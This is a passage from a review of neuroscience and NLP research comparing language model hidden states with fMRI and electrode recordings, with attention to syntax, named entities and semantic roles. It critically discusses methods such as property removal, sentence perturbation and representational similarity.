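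Parts of speech, named entities and semantic roles were not among them. Tense and number are forms that verbs and nouns take, so they are related to part of speech, but none of the six distinguishes a noun from a verb. The method works like this:

1. Run the story through BERT, with up to 20 preceding words as context, and keep the hidden states of every layer.
2. Label each word with the property of its sentence, so that every word in a past-tense sentence counts as "past".
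3. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the hidden states from the label.
4. Subtract the prediction from the hidden states.
5. Fit one encoding model to the original hidden states and another to what is left, and compare their brain scores.

If $t_i$ is the label of word $i$ and $\hat\theta$ holds the regression weights, the remaining vector is

$$h_i' = h_i - t_i\,\hat{\theta}$$

Suppose one of BERT's 768 numbers is 0.4 higher on average in past-tense sentences than in present-tense ones. The regression estimates this difference, and subtracting its prediction removes the difference while leaving the other differences between words. Oota and colleagues got similar results with the repeated projections used in amnesic probing.

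They then checked the removal with probes. The table gives the range of accuracy over the 12 layers, in percent:

| Property | Classes | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 3 | 70–75 | 42–48 |
| Tree depth | 3 | 76–79 | 39–47 |
| Top constituents | 2 | 77–80 | 43–49 |
| Tense | 2 | 87–89 | 43–59 |
| Subject number | 2 | 92–97 | 49–56 |
| Object number | 2 | 93–95 | 47–55 |

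Most of the two-class probes did little or no better than guessing after the removal. Some of the properties were also coarse. The original task for top constituents has 20 classes, which the researchers merged into two to reduce the overlap between properties, so "top constituents" in their results means a division of the story's sentences into two broad types.

Removing any one of the six properties significantly lowered the brain score at every layer, both across the whole brain and in the language regions. The losses were largest in the middle and late layers, but they were small in absolute terms. On the published chart for top constituents, all scores lie between 0.06 and 0.11, so no layer lost more than 0.05. With all six properties removed, BERT still predicted a substantial part of the activity it had predicted before.

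Removing a random label had no significant effect, which suggests that the subtraction itself did not cause the losses. But the researchers drew a new random label for each word, whereas the real labels stay the same for a whole sentence. Each brain image covers about four words and the blood response lasts for seconds, so the random labels largely average out, unlike the real ones. Drawing one random label per sentence would be a stricter control. Oota and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction also removes anything that happens to correlate with the property in this story.

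### Syntax and the middle-layer peak

BERT's brain scores were highest in the middle layers, and the researchers wanted to know which property was responsible. For each property, they calculated how much the removal lowered probe accuracy at each layer and how much it lowered the brain score there, then correlated the two across layers:

| Property | Whole brain | Inferior frontal gyrus | Anterior temporal lobe | Posterior cingulate cortex |
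|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Tree depth | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Top constituents | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Tense | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Subject number | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Object number | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The two syntactic properties had the highest correlations for the whole brain. Oota and colleagues concluded that top constituents account for the peak in the middle layers in all the language regions, and that tree depth contributes in the temporal and frontal regions. They reported similar results for GPT-2.

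The correlation across layers is weaker evidence than the losses themselves. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation between layers, and with 12 layers, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to reach the usual significance threshold. The probe's accuracy for top constituents varied by about 3 points across layers before the removal and by about 6 points after it, when the probe could only guess. Much of the variation in the loss across layers may therefore come from chance differences between failed probes.

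The regional differences are also hard to interpret. The researchers linked tense and number to the posterior cingulate cortex, an area associated with word meaning, but top constituents had a slightly higher correlation there than tense or number did.

### Grammatical labels, static embeddings and attention heads

Kumar and colleagues compared how well different sets of features predicted the same brain activity. They used fMRI recordings of 63 people listening to stories and examined ten regions, from early auditory cortex to areas that help people follow a narrative. One set of features recorded which of 14 parts of speech and 25 grammatical dependencies occurred during each brain image. The others were static embeddings and the internal vectors of BERT-base.

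The grammatical labels predicted activity poorly. BERT's hidden states did significantly better in nine of the ten regions, and they beat the static embeddings in several. This doesn't mean that the brain ignores word class, because BERT had other advantages over the labels. Its vectors distinguish "equipment" from "director", which have identical labels, and reflect the words' contexts. BERT also supplied 9,216 numbers from its 12 layers, compared with 39 labels.

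The researchers then looked at BERT's attention heads. BERT-base has 12 in each layer, or 144 in all, and each outputs 64 numbers per token. Together, these outputs predicted brain activity about as well as the hidden states did, and they were more specific to particular layers. The progression from auditory to frontal areas that Kumar and colleagues found came from the attention outputs, while most areas matched late hidden states best. The best layer averaged 7.2 for attention outputs and 8.9 for hidden states.

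To relate the attention heads to grammar, the researchers gave each head two scores. One measured how well a probe could detect a dependency, such as a verb's direct object, from the head's output. The other measured how well the head predicted activity in a brain region. A high correlation between the two scores across all 144 heads means that the better a probe can detect the dependency from a head's output, the better that head tends to predict the region's activity.

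This correlation was relatively high for most dependencies in the angular gyrus and the middle frontal gyrus, and close to zero in two medial prefrontal regions. In the inferior frontal gyrus, which researchers have long associated with syntax, it appeared only for clausal complements, such as "that it rained" in "she said that it rained". GPT-2 gave higher correlations in this region, but its correlations differed less between regions. The correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the numbers among the heads within each layer, and in an untrained BERT, so it depends on the different functions that heads learn in training.

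The best head for a dependency generally predicted brain activity better than the dependency's label did, even after the researchers reduced the head's 64 numbers to one. These heads therefore contain information beyond the label, which could account for the match with the brain. One candidate is how far back in the text a head attends. Prefrontal and left anterior temporal areas gave more weight to heads that attend further back, and this distance had a correlation of 0.65 with one of the main patterns of difference between regions.

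Kumar and colleagues didn't test heads for parts of speech, entities or semantic roles. Direct objects are often patients, but a patient can also be the grammatical subject, like "the equipment" in "The equipment was brought to Toronto".

### Changing the sentences

In Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, the researchers altered the text instead of the hidden states. Ten people had read 627 ordinary sentences in a scanner. The researchers fitted encoding models to GPT2-XL's vectors for the original sentences, then tested them on its vectors for altered versions. The brain recordings stayed the same throughout. These are the raw brain scores in the language network, from the best layer for each version:

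| What GPT2-XL received | Brain score |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.35 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 |
| All words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Content words only (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) | 0.28 |
| Nouns only | 0.21 |
| Function words only (such as "the" and "in") | 0.06 |
| Paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
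| Random sentence | 0.01 |
| Random words | 0.03 |

Reversed sentences scored about three quarters as high as the originals, while function words alone scored hardly better than random words. Kauf and colleagues concluded that the match depends mainly on what the words mean, and much less on word order or function words.

The score for another sentence from the same passage is less impressive than it looks, because about 54% of the sentences stayed in their original positions. The passages had only three or four sentences, and the researchers could swap only those in the same test set. In a second version, they reduced this share to 17%, and the main pattern held.

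The results are better evidence about how GPT2-XL summarizes a sentence than about syntax in general. The researchers represented each sentence by the vector of its final full stop. If reversing the words hardly changes that vector, the brain score can't fall far, even if the brain's response would change a lot. Across layers and alterations, brain scores were higher when the altered sentence's vector stayed close to the original one (r = 0.72). GPT2-XL might also partly reconstruct the original sentence from the scrambled words.

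An encoding model might also fail on altered sentences only because it was not fitted to any like them. Kauf and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with encoding models fitted to altered sentences, and with and without the preceding sentences as context. The four versions gave similar patterns, with an average correlation of 0.84. The results are still limited because fMRI is slow and people saw each sentence all at once. Plausibility also often makes it clear who did what, so structure might have a larger effect in sentences where only word order shows this.

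The deletions also don't isolate part of speech, because deleting every verb removes the verbs' meanings along with the information that they are verbs. The researchers counted proper names as nouns, so names stayed in every version that kept nouns.

### Training without meaning or without syntax

Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models*, withheld information from the start. They trained models on three versions of a large collection of novels:

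- The full version kept the text as it was.
- The meaning version kept only content words. "The director brought the equipment to Toronto" would become "director brought equipment Toronto".
- The syntax version replaced each word with a code for its part of speech, its grammatical form and the number of phrases that end there. "Director" would become a code that any other singular noun in the same position could share.

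They trained static GloVe embeddings and a four-layer GPT-2 on each version, and altered the GPT-2 for the meaning version so it couldn't use word order. They then used the models' vectors to predict fMRI recordings of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*, and measured the improvement over a baseline of loudness, word rate and word frequency.

Probes confirmed that the separation of syntax and meaning worked, though imperfectly. From the syntax models' vectors, the probes identified the syntactic code with more than 95% accuracy, but a word's category of meaning with only about 25%, compared with 16% for guessing. From the meaning models' vectors, they identified the category of meaning with over 80% accuracy, but still identified the syntactic code with 45%. Most of the syntactic information left in the meaning models' vectors was part of speech and grammatical form, because a list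 of content words still shows which ones are nouns.

Both kinds of model predicted activity across a wide network in both hemispheres, but their best regions differed more on the left. For GPT-2, Pasquiou and colleagues took the 10% of voxels that each version predicted best, then divided the number of voxels in both groups by the number in at least one. The result was 0.20 in the left hemisphere and 0.60 in the right. Syntactic features predicted activity best along the superior temporal lobe and in parts of the inferior frontal gyrus, while semantic features did best in the posterior middle temporal gyrus and angular gyrus.

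Adding the syntax vectors to the meaning vectors improved predictions only in a few areas, mainly in the temporal and inferior frontal lobes, while adding meaning to syntax improved them throughout the network. GPT-2 trained on the full text predicted activity better than the combined vectors in most of the brain, but the full-text static embeddings did not. Meaning and syntax therefore seem to predict more when a model can use them together in context. Part of GPT-2's advantage may come from words missing from the meaning version, such as pronouns, which often refer to the participants in an event.

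The syntax models always combine part of speech with grammatical form and phrase endings. The researchers warn that some of the effect they found could come from speech rhythm, because speakers tend to shorten determiners and pause at the ends of sentences.

### Do these findings conflict?

The three methods answer different questions:

| Method | What changes | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
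| Removal (Oota and colleagues) | the hidden states, after BERT has read the intact story | how much the prediction relies on information that a linear model can connect with one label |
| Perturbation (Kauf and colleagues) | the sentences given to a fully trained model | how much of the match survives when the model reads something else |
| Withholding (Pasquiou and colleagues) | the text used for training and testing | how much the remaining information can predict on its own |

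The apparent conflict is that top constituents and tree depth mattered most in BERT, while word meaning mattered most in GPT2-XL. But Oota and colleagues never removed word meaning, so their results can't show that syntax matters more. They also ranked the properties by how well each one explained the changes from layer to layer, not by how much of the total score depended on it. An invented example shows why these can differ. Suppose word meaning and syntax explain these shares of a region's variance:

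| Layer | Word meaning | Syntax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 7 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 11 | 4.0% | 0.7% | 4.7% |

Word meaning accounts for most of the prediction of brain activity at every layer, but the peak at layer 7 comes entirely from syntax. Removing syntax would flatten the curve across layers, and scrambling the sentence would lower the score only slightly, so both published results could be right.

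Results also differ on how well grammar alone predicts brain activity. Function words predicted almost nothing for GPT2-XL, and grammatical labels predicted little for Kumar and colleagues, while the syntax models predicted activity widely. The syntax codes describe content words too, so they hold much more grammatical information than a list of function words. GPT-2 trained on these codes predicted activity better than static embeddings of the same codes across much of the temporal and frontal lobes, so a sequence of word classes seems more useful than the class of each word separately.

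On balance, word meaning contributes most to the match in fMRI, and syntax makes a smaller, more localized contribution. Pasquiou and colleagues also found that meaning accounted for more of the variance than syntax in most of the brain. The evidence that syntax causes the match to peak in the middle layers is much weaker.

### A small part of the hidden state

All of these studies start from features that linguists have named, but Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, started from brain recordings and looked for the directions in the models' hidden states that predict them. They used recordings from electrodes in the brain, made during a podcast and a film, and fMRI recordings made during spoken stories. The models included GPT-2, Llama 3 and RoBERTa.

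Their method, reduced-rank regression, begins with an ordinary ridge regression. If $X$ holds the hidden states and $W$ the weights, the predicted brain activity is $\hat{Y} = XW$. The method finds the $k$ patterns across electrodes or voxels that account for most of $\hat{Y}$, collects them in $V_k$, and traces them back to directions in the hidden states:

$$A_k = W V_k$$

The researchers then kept only those $k$ directions, fitted a new encoding model, and increased $k$ until the scores reached 99% of their maximum.

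Only 1% to 3% of the dimensions were enough. In the podcast recordings, the average was 20 dimensions, or 1.25% of the 1,600 in a GPT2-XL hidden state. When the researchers instead used the directions along which the hidden states vary most, they generally needed hundreds. Directions learned from some participants also worked for a new participant, but transferred only partly to other recordings.

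Twenty directions can still carry many features, because each direction mixes several. Paris and Finn trained probes on these directions and on the same number of high-variance directions. In all three datasets, when few directions were used, a word's position in its sentence and GPT-2's uncertainty about the next word were easier to decode from the brain-predictive directions than from the high-variance ones. A word's concreteness was easier to decode only from the fMRI directions. The overall pattern of features was similar in the two electrode datasets (r = 0.70) but unrelated to the pattern in fMRI (r = −0.11 and −0.12), so which features count as "brain-relevant" depends partly on how researchers record the brain.

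They tested part of speech in all three datasets, and in the podcast they also tested whether a word belonged to a name. They single out neither feature, and they didn't test semantic roles. A feature that stands out may not be what drives the prediction. Probes could predict the loudness of the speech from these directions even though the models had received only a transcript, so loudness must correlate with something in the words.

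The small number of directions may also be due more to the recordings than to the models. Coarse or noisy measurements might capture only a few tens of distinguishable patterns, even if the brain uses more.

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) breaks hidden states down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Most of the features that best predicted brain activity were among the most general, meaning that they characterise the model's representations broadly. This is compatible with the low-rank result, since a general feature need not lie along the directions of greatest variation.

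### Models that start from sound

Models that process recorded speech let researchers test the whole sequence from sound to meaning. Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025) analysed three of them, Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM, in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance of audio models*, which appeared in *PLOS Computational Biology* in October 2026. They used the same brain recordings as Paris and Finn, from nine epilepsy patients listening to a podcast, so the two studies are not based on independent samples of patients.

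The researchers used variance partitioning to compare each layer with six sets of features. Three sets described the sound, one described the phonemes (speech sounds such as "b" or "sh"), and one described the syntax, using 50 part-of-speech tags, 45 dependency labels and a marker for very common words. For the sixth set, which described meaning, they had GPT-4 answer 56 yes-or-no questions about each word, with different amounts of context.

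These features could account for more than 95% of the variance in brain activity that the speech models' earliest layers predicted, and more than 75% of the variance that the last layers predicted. The part that only the models predicted grew with layer depth and was largest in the superior temporal and inferior frontal gyri.

The features behind the match also changed from layer to layer. HuBERT's layer 0 predicted 90% of the variance that the sound spectrum predicted, but later layers predicted as little as 61%. For phonemes, this share rose to about 95% in the middle-to-late layers, and for syntax and meaning it rose more gradually and peaked even later. Later layers therefore gained higher-level information partly by replacing detail about the sound. Adding the six feature sets to Whisper's best layer raised its average brain score from 0.073 to 0.085, because they supplied some information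 that the layer lacked.

This progression is clearer than any found in the text models, and it fits the contrast Pasquiou drew in his thesis between models that start from sound and models that start from words. But it mainly separates sound from language and doesn't establish an order among parts of speech, entities and roles. Shimizu and colleagues also stress that shared variance can't show that a model computes a feature or that the brain represents it in the same form.

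The feature sets also overlap. The questions about meaning include whether the text contains a proper noun and whether it mentions a specific location, which are close to part-of-speech and named-entity labels, so some of what the study counts as meaning could come from names. Separating meaning from names would require a feature set for entity types alone and another for semantic roles, which none of the six sets labels directly.

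## Do brains and models represent word classes, names and semantic roles alike?

Neuroscientists have also studied word classes, names and semantic roles without language models, by looking for brain damage that impairs one of them or brain activity that changes with it. Most of the work on word classes and names predates comparisons with models and addresses somewhat different questions from probing studies. The comparison is more direct for semantic roles, because one study tested brains and models on the same sentences.

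### Nouns, verbs, objects and actions

Brain damage can leave people with trouble producing verbs but not nouns, or the reverse. Trouble with verbs tends to follow damage to the left frontal lobe, and trouble with nouns tends to follow damage to the left temporal lobe. In 1991, Alfonso Caramazza and Argye Hillis described one patient who had difficulty with verbs only in speech and another who had difficulty with them only in writing. Even words that belong to both classes, such as "crack", were harder for these patients as verbs than as nouns.

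This may not show that the brain organises words by grammatical class. Most nouns in such tests name objects and most verbs name actions, and even a word that can be either, such as "crack", names a thing as a noun and an act as a verb. The frontal lobe contains areas that plan movement, and the temporal lobe contains areas that recognise objects, so damage to either could affect one class more than the other because of what the words mean.

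In 2006, Gabriella Vigliocco and colleagues tried to separate word class from meaning by using Italian nouns and verbs that all referred to events. Words about movement activated a motor area more than words about sensations did, whether they were nouns or verbs, and no area responded specifically to either class. In a 2011 review, Vigliocco and others concluded that most reported differences between nouns and verbs come from the difference between objects and actions, or from the extra grammatical work that verbs require.

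Studies of whole sentences also find a lot of overlap. Anderson et al. (2018) described each word with 65 ratings of people's experience with what it refers to, and used the ratings to interpret brain activity during reading. The same left temporal, parietal and frontal regions carried information about subjects, verbs and objects. The ratings don't measure grammar, so the overlap concerns the meanings of nouns and verbs, and the regions might still encode word class in some other way.

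The same problem affects probes of language models. Words for things have similar static embeddings, so a probe could label "equipment" a noun because its embedding resembles those of other words for things. A fairer comparison would test both people in a scanner and models on event nouns, such as "arrival", and verbs, such as "arrived". Brain research has also concentrated on two of the 12 to 45 tags that probes distinguish, so it provides little evidence about the rest.

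### Names and the front of the temporal lobe

Brain damage can also impair proper names while largely sparing ordinary nouns. In 1988, Carlo Semenza and Marina Zettin described a patient who could hardly produce the name of any person or place, though he could describe the people he could not name.

In 1996, Hanna Damasio and colleagues linked this kind of difficulty to a location in the brain. They asked more than a hundred people with brain damage to name famous faces, animals and tools from pictures. Trouble naming people was associated with damage to the left temporal pole, the front tip of the temporal lobe, and trouble naming animals and tools with damage further back. Scans of healthy people showed a similar arrangement. In 2001, Thomas Grabowski and colleagues found that the left temporal pole was also active when healthy people named famous landmarks, so it seems to be involved in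 naming unique things in general.

These findings correspond only loosely to the named-entity labels in probing. The patients had to find the name for a face, whereas a probe is given the name and classifies it by type. A patient who can describe a politician but not name her has lost access to a word, but still knows that she is a person. And if the same region helps to name both people and landmarks, it doesn't make the distinction between "person" and "place" that entity labels make. The temporal pole results are closer to the part-of-speech tag for proper nouns.

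The region isn't specific to names either. People with semantic dementia, a disease that begins in the anterior temporal lobes, gradually lose the meanings of ordinary words too. *Neural encoding of semantic structures during sentence production* cites many MEG studies in which the left anterior temporal lobe became active when people combined two words, such as "red" and "boat". The language network, as Fedorenko and colleagues define it, also extends forward to the temporal pole. So if a model's layer predicts activity there, that isn't evidence that the layer represents names. To test for that, researchers could add labels for people, places and organisations to an encoding model and check whether they predict any activity that a single label for proper nouns does not.

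### Does syntax have its own region?

Some researchers, including Angela Friederici, assign syntax to specialised areas in the left inferior frontal gyrus and the posterior temporal lobe. An influential 2011 experiment by Christophe Pallier and colleagues used 12-word sequences that formed either short or longer phrases. Activity rose with phrase length in several left-hemisphere areas. When the researchers replaced the content words with nonsense words, activity still rose with phrase length in the inferior frontal gyrus and part of the posterior temporal lobe, which suggested that those areas build structure regardless of meaning.

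In 2020, Evelina Fedorenko, Idan Blank and others looked for brain regions that respond more strongly to syntax than to word meaning, using three kinds of test that earlier researchers had taken as evidence for such a preference. In one, people read sentences that contained either a grammatical error or a word that didn't make sense. In the other two, they read pairs of sentences that differed only in their words or only in their structure. The whole language network responded to both kinds of difference. No region responded more strongly to syntax than to word meaning, and some responded more strongly to word meaning. In 2024, Cory Shain and others studied phrase structure again, using nonsense and real words, and also found that the whole network was sensitive to both syntax and meaning.

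The later studies located the language areas separately in each person, so their results are more convincing, at least as evidence against a large region that handles only syntax. They can't rule out smaller groups of neurons with a preference for syntax, because each voxel contains many neurons.

Which models most resemble the brain depends on how this dispute is resolved. If syntax had its own region, a model with a separate layer for syntax would be more like the brain. If every language region handles both syntax and meaning, the better match would be the arrangement that Niu and colleagues proposed for BERT, in which both are present in every layer.

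### Phrases and sentences at different rhythms

*Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (An, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a difference between brain regions, but the difference is between phrases and sentences, not between syntax and meaning. Participants heard Chinese speech at four syllables per second. Every two syllables formed a phrase and every four formed a sentence, so phrases came twice a second and sentences once a second. Brain activity that repeats once a second must follow something about the sentences, because the syllables come faster.

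The researchers recorded brain activity in 26 people through implanted electrodes. They gave text with the same structure to GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, GLM-4 and two versions of Gemma. They treated each syllable as lasting a quarter of a second and looked for the two rhythms in the neurons of each layer's feed-forward network.

Within each model, the layers with the most sentence neurons also tended to have the most phrase neurons, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.99. These were early layers in Gemma, middle layers in GPT-2 and later layers in Llama and GLM-4. In the brain, electrodes that tracked phrases became rarer from the auditory cortex towards the inferior frontal gyrus, while electrodes that tracked sentences became more common. An and colleagues concluded that the brain separates the two levels by region, whereas models process them in the same layers.

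The conclusion about the brain rests partly on weak statistics. Across the 12 regions, the correlation between the share of phrase electrodes and the share of sentence electrodes was −0.17 in the left hemisphere and −0.20 in the right. Neither was significant, which the researchers took as a sign that the two levels are independent. With only 12 regions, however, the true correlation could be between about −0.7 and 0.4. That is well below the near-perfect agreement in some of the models, but it doesn't rule out moderate overlap. Each region also had far fewer electrodes than a model's layer has neurons, and the resulting noise would pull the correlation towards zero.

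Another problem concerns word class. Suppose that the sentences all follow one pattern, like "old dogs chase cats" and "new plans need money":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word class | adjective | noun | verb | noun | |
| Neuron that responds only to nouns | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | twice a second |
| Neuron that responds only to verbs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | once a second, with an equally strong component at twice a second |

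The noun neuron would count as a phrase neuron and the verb neuron as both a phrase and a sentence neuron, although neither combines any words. An and colleagues knew that regular patterns of words can produce such rhythms, and they compared the results with shuffled text. But shuffling removes both the phrases and the regular positions of nouns and verbs, so the comparison can't show which of the two produced the rhythm. A better control would keep each word class in a fixed position without forming phrases.

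They also measured how similar the responses of model neurons were to those of electrodes. For GPT-2, the average correlation was 0.65 in the left hemisphere and 0.44 in the right, but these averages include only the 100 best matches. In the left hemisphere, the hippocampus (0.70) and primary auditory cortex (0.68) scored about as high as the inferior frontal gyrus (0.69). The measure therefore seems to capture something more general than the structure of language, such as the rhythm.

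### Agents and patients in the brain

To study semantic roles, researchers can compare sentences that have the same words but different meanings. In 2015, Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene scanned people reading sentences such as "The truck hit the ball" and "The ball hit the truck". *A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain* describes how a linear classifier, much like a linear probe, could distinguish such meanings using activity in the left mid-superior temporal cortex, part of the upper temporal lobe. One patch of this region carried information about the agent and a neighbouring patch about the patient. Damage to the region also makes it harder for people to work out who did what to whom.

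Frankland and Greene (2020), in *Two Ways to Build a Thought*, then asked how general these roles are. In "The moose chased the cow", the moose could have the broad role of agent, which it would share with a moose that attacks, or the narrow role of chaser. They combined six animals and eight verbs into every possible sentence with two different animals, 240 in all, and scanned people reading them. Each sentence was randomly made active or passive, so the agent came first in some and last in others.

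They analysed the scans of 48 people with three simple encoding models. One recorded only which nouns appeared, the second recorded each noun with its broad role, and the third recorded each noun with its narrow role. The table shows whether each model predicted the activity for new sentences:

| Region | Nouns only | Broad roles | Narrow roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left mid-superior temporal cortex | no (p = 0.47) | nearly (p = 0.078) | no (p = 0.41) |
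| Anterior medial prefrontal cortex | no (p = 0.28) | no (p = 0.64) | yes (p = 0.008) |
| Front of the left hippocampus | no (p = 0.97) | no (p = 0.92) | worse than chance (p = 0.04) |

The temporal region seemed to use broad roles and the prefrontal region narrow ones. Sentences that shared a narrow role produced less similar activity in the hippocampus than other sentences did, perhaps because the hippocampus keeps memories of similar events separate.

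Frankland and Greene also used verbs of perception and emotion to separate roles from grammar. In "The hawk frightened the moose", the grammatical subject causes the event. In "The hawk noticed the moose", the subject is affected by it. A model that grouped nouns by cause and effect predicted activity in the temporal region (p = 0.01), while models based on grammatical subject and object (p = 0.16) or on word order (p = 0.71) did not. This suggests, but only tentatively, that the region represents what happened in the event and not just the grammar, because the direct comparison between the cause-and-effect model and the grammatical one was not significant (p = 0.14).

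The separation between agents and patients is also uncertain. The 2020 study again found information about agents and patients in neighbouring patches, arranged as before, but what the two patches represented did not differ significantly. The two studies also share some participants. The evidence that the upper left temporal lobe distinguishes roles is therefore stronger than the evidence that it represents agents and patients in separate places.

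Areas that control speech follow word order instead. In *Decoding words during sentence production*, people spoke sentences aloud while electrodes recorded from the surface of their brains. Some sentences were passives, such as "Frankenstein is being hit by Dracula", in which the patient comes first. In the sensorimotor cortex, which controls the movements of speech, activity for the words appeared in the order people said them, whether the agent or the patient came first.

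The layers that a role probe used in BERT depended on how the labels defined the roles, and in a loose parallel, the brain regions that carry role information seem to depend on how specific the roles are. The prefrontal region and the hippocampus lie outside the language network, so a study that compares models only with that network would miss any narrow roles that those two areas represent.

Brains and models may differ more in how they attach the role to the word. *A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain* proposes that one group of neurons represents the word and another marks its role. "Truck" would then have the same pattern in the first group whether the truck hits something or something hits it. A transformer has to represent both the word and its role in a single vector for the token. The paper's simulation reproduces the 2015 results, which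 shows that such an arrangement could work but not that the brain uses it.

### Brains and transformers on the same sentences

The most direct comparison of roles in brains and models comes from the sentence-reading study by Fodor and colleagues, who revised it in May 2026. The 30 participants read each of the 108 sentences four times in a powerful 7-tesla scanner. The sentences came in six sets of 18. Each set started from a base sentence, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director", which the researchers varied in several ways. For example:

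- Modified: they added details such as the time, place or manner of the event.
- Substituted: they replaced the subject, verb or object.
- Swapped: they exchanged the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

The 918 closely matched pairs come from within these sets.

The researchers compared four ways of representing a sentence. The simplest averaged the static embeddings of its words. The second was a vector from a transformer, and they averaged the results from five transformers. The third was a graph that links the event to its participants. For the fourth, GPT-4 divided each sentence into eight parts, such as verb, agent, patient and location, and each part received the average static embedding of its words. The similarity of two sentences was then a weighted average over the parts:

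$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_r w_r s_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

Here $s_r$ is the similarity of the two sentences' words in role $r$, or 0 if only one sentence has that role. The weight $w_r$ is 3 for the verb, 2 for the main participants and 0.5 for details such as time and place. The base sentence and its swapped version contain the same words, but this method gives them a low similarity because the agent is the cameraman in one and the director in the other.

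The table shows how well each method's similarities correlated with those in the language network, and with similarity ratings from another group of people, for the 918 matched pairs:

| Method | Brain | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Meaning graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Role-tagged vectors | 0.070 | 0.698 |

Transformers matched the brain significantly better than averaged words did, and role-tagged vectors matched it significantly better than transformers did. The researchers had predicted this order from an earlier study of human ratings, *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning* (Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki, 2025). Role-tagged vectors and the graph did not differ significantly in how well they matched the brain.

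Methods that compared only the sentences' grammatical trees matched the brain poorly, because they barely reflected which words filled which positions.

### Why some of the correlations are negative

A negative correlation doesn't mean that the brain treats similar words as different. It comes from the design of the sentences, in which the pairs that share the most words often differ the most in meaning. These similarities are invented:

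| Pair | Brain | Averaged word vectors | Role-tagged vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base and modified | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Base and substituted | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Base and swapped | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The averaged vectors rank the three pairs in the opposite order from the brain, so their rank correlation with the brain is −1, while that of the role-tagged vectors is 1. Adding a pair of unrelated sentences, with a similarity of 0.05 in the brain and 0.10 for the averaged vectors, raises the averaged vectors' correlation from −1 to 0.2, because the unrelated pair is the least similar in both.

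The real data showed the same pattern. Across all 5,778 pairs, most of which had few words in common, every method correlated positively with the brain, and transformers did no better than averaged word vectors (a difference of 0.001). This helps explain why studies with ordinary stories, whose passages also differ in their words, can report a good match between transformers and the brain without testing semantic roles.

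The positive correlations are also very small. A rank correlation of 0.070 accounts for about half a percent of the variation in the ranks. Much of the remaining variation is probably noise, since the correlations were generally larger when the researchers first averaged the brain similarities over all participants. The results therefore support the ranking of the methods better than they support the claim that any of them describes the brain well.

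### The puzzle of the human ratings

If the brain similarities reflect meaning, people's judgements of meaning should predict them. Fodor and colleagues collected ratings from 502 people and kept those of 486. On the matched pairs, these ratings had a correlation close to zero with activity in the language network, between the correlations for the transformers and the role-tagged vectors. Random disagreement between raters can't explain this, because the average ratings from two halves of the group had a corrected correlation of 0.954.

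The researchers suggest that the tasks were too different. The raters saw many pairs of related sentences, which drew attention to small differences, while a separate group in the scanner read one sentence at a time. The instructions may also have played a part. They asked raters to consider the meanings of the individual words as well as the overall idea, so a swapped pair would gain some similarity from its shared words. People's similarity ratings for swapped pairs were lower than the scores from an OpenAI model but higher than those from the role-tagged vectors.

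This explanation is plausible, but the result still weakens the study because the brain similarities could partly reflect something other than meaning, such as the appearance of the text. In reviews of the revised study, a referee pointed out that the methods based on structure matched the visual cortex especially well, and that their match elsewhere shrank when the researchers controlled for activity in visual areas. Fodor and colleagues replied that this control reduced correlations much more for most transformers than for the role-tagged vectors. The advantage of the role-tagged vectors is therefore unlikely to come entirely from how the sentences look.

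The match to the brain also depends on the similarity measure. It became much worse when the researchers compared the same meaning graphs with a different measure. They accept that each correlation describes both a representation and the way of comparing it.

### Do the transformers lack semantic roles?

In the first round of review, another referee objected that a low correlation doesn't show that transformers fail to encode sentence structure, because the structure could be present alongside many other kinds of information, in a form this method doesn't detect. The referee suggested training a linear classifier on the models' vectors as a more direct test.

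Fodor and colleagues agreed that their results don't show that roles are missing, and they added a passage to the study saying so. They claim instead that exchanging the roles changes the brain's overall pattern of activity more, relative to other changes, than it changes a transformer's vector. They also asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the sentences, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838 on the matched pairs, higher than any other method. GPT-4 had also supplied the labels for the role-tagged vectors, so a transformer clearly can identify who did what to whom.

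This is compatible with successful probes for semantic roles, because a probe can reweight a vector's numbers and similarity analysis can't. Take an invented vector of 1,000 numbers, each either 1 or −1. Suppose that swapping the roles reverses the sign of 20 of them, and that adding a few details to the sentence reverses 100. The cosine similarities to the original are

$$\text{swapped: } \frac{980 - 20}{1000} = 0.96 \qquad\qquad \text{modified: } \frac{900 - 100}{1000} = 0.80$$

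A probe could identify the roles perfectly from those 20 numbers, but the swapped sentence is still more similar overall to the original than the modified sentence is.

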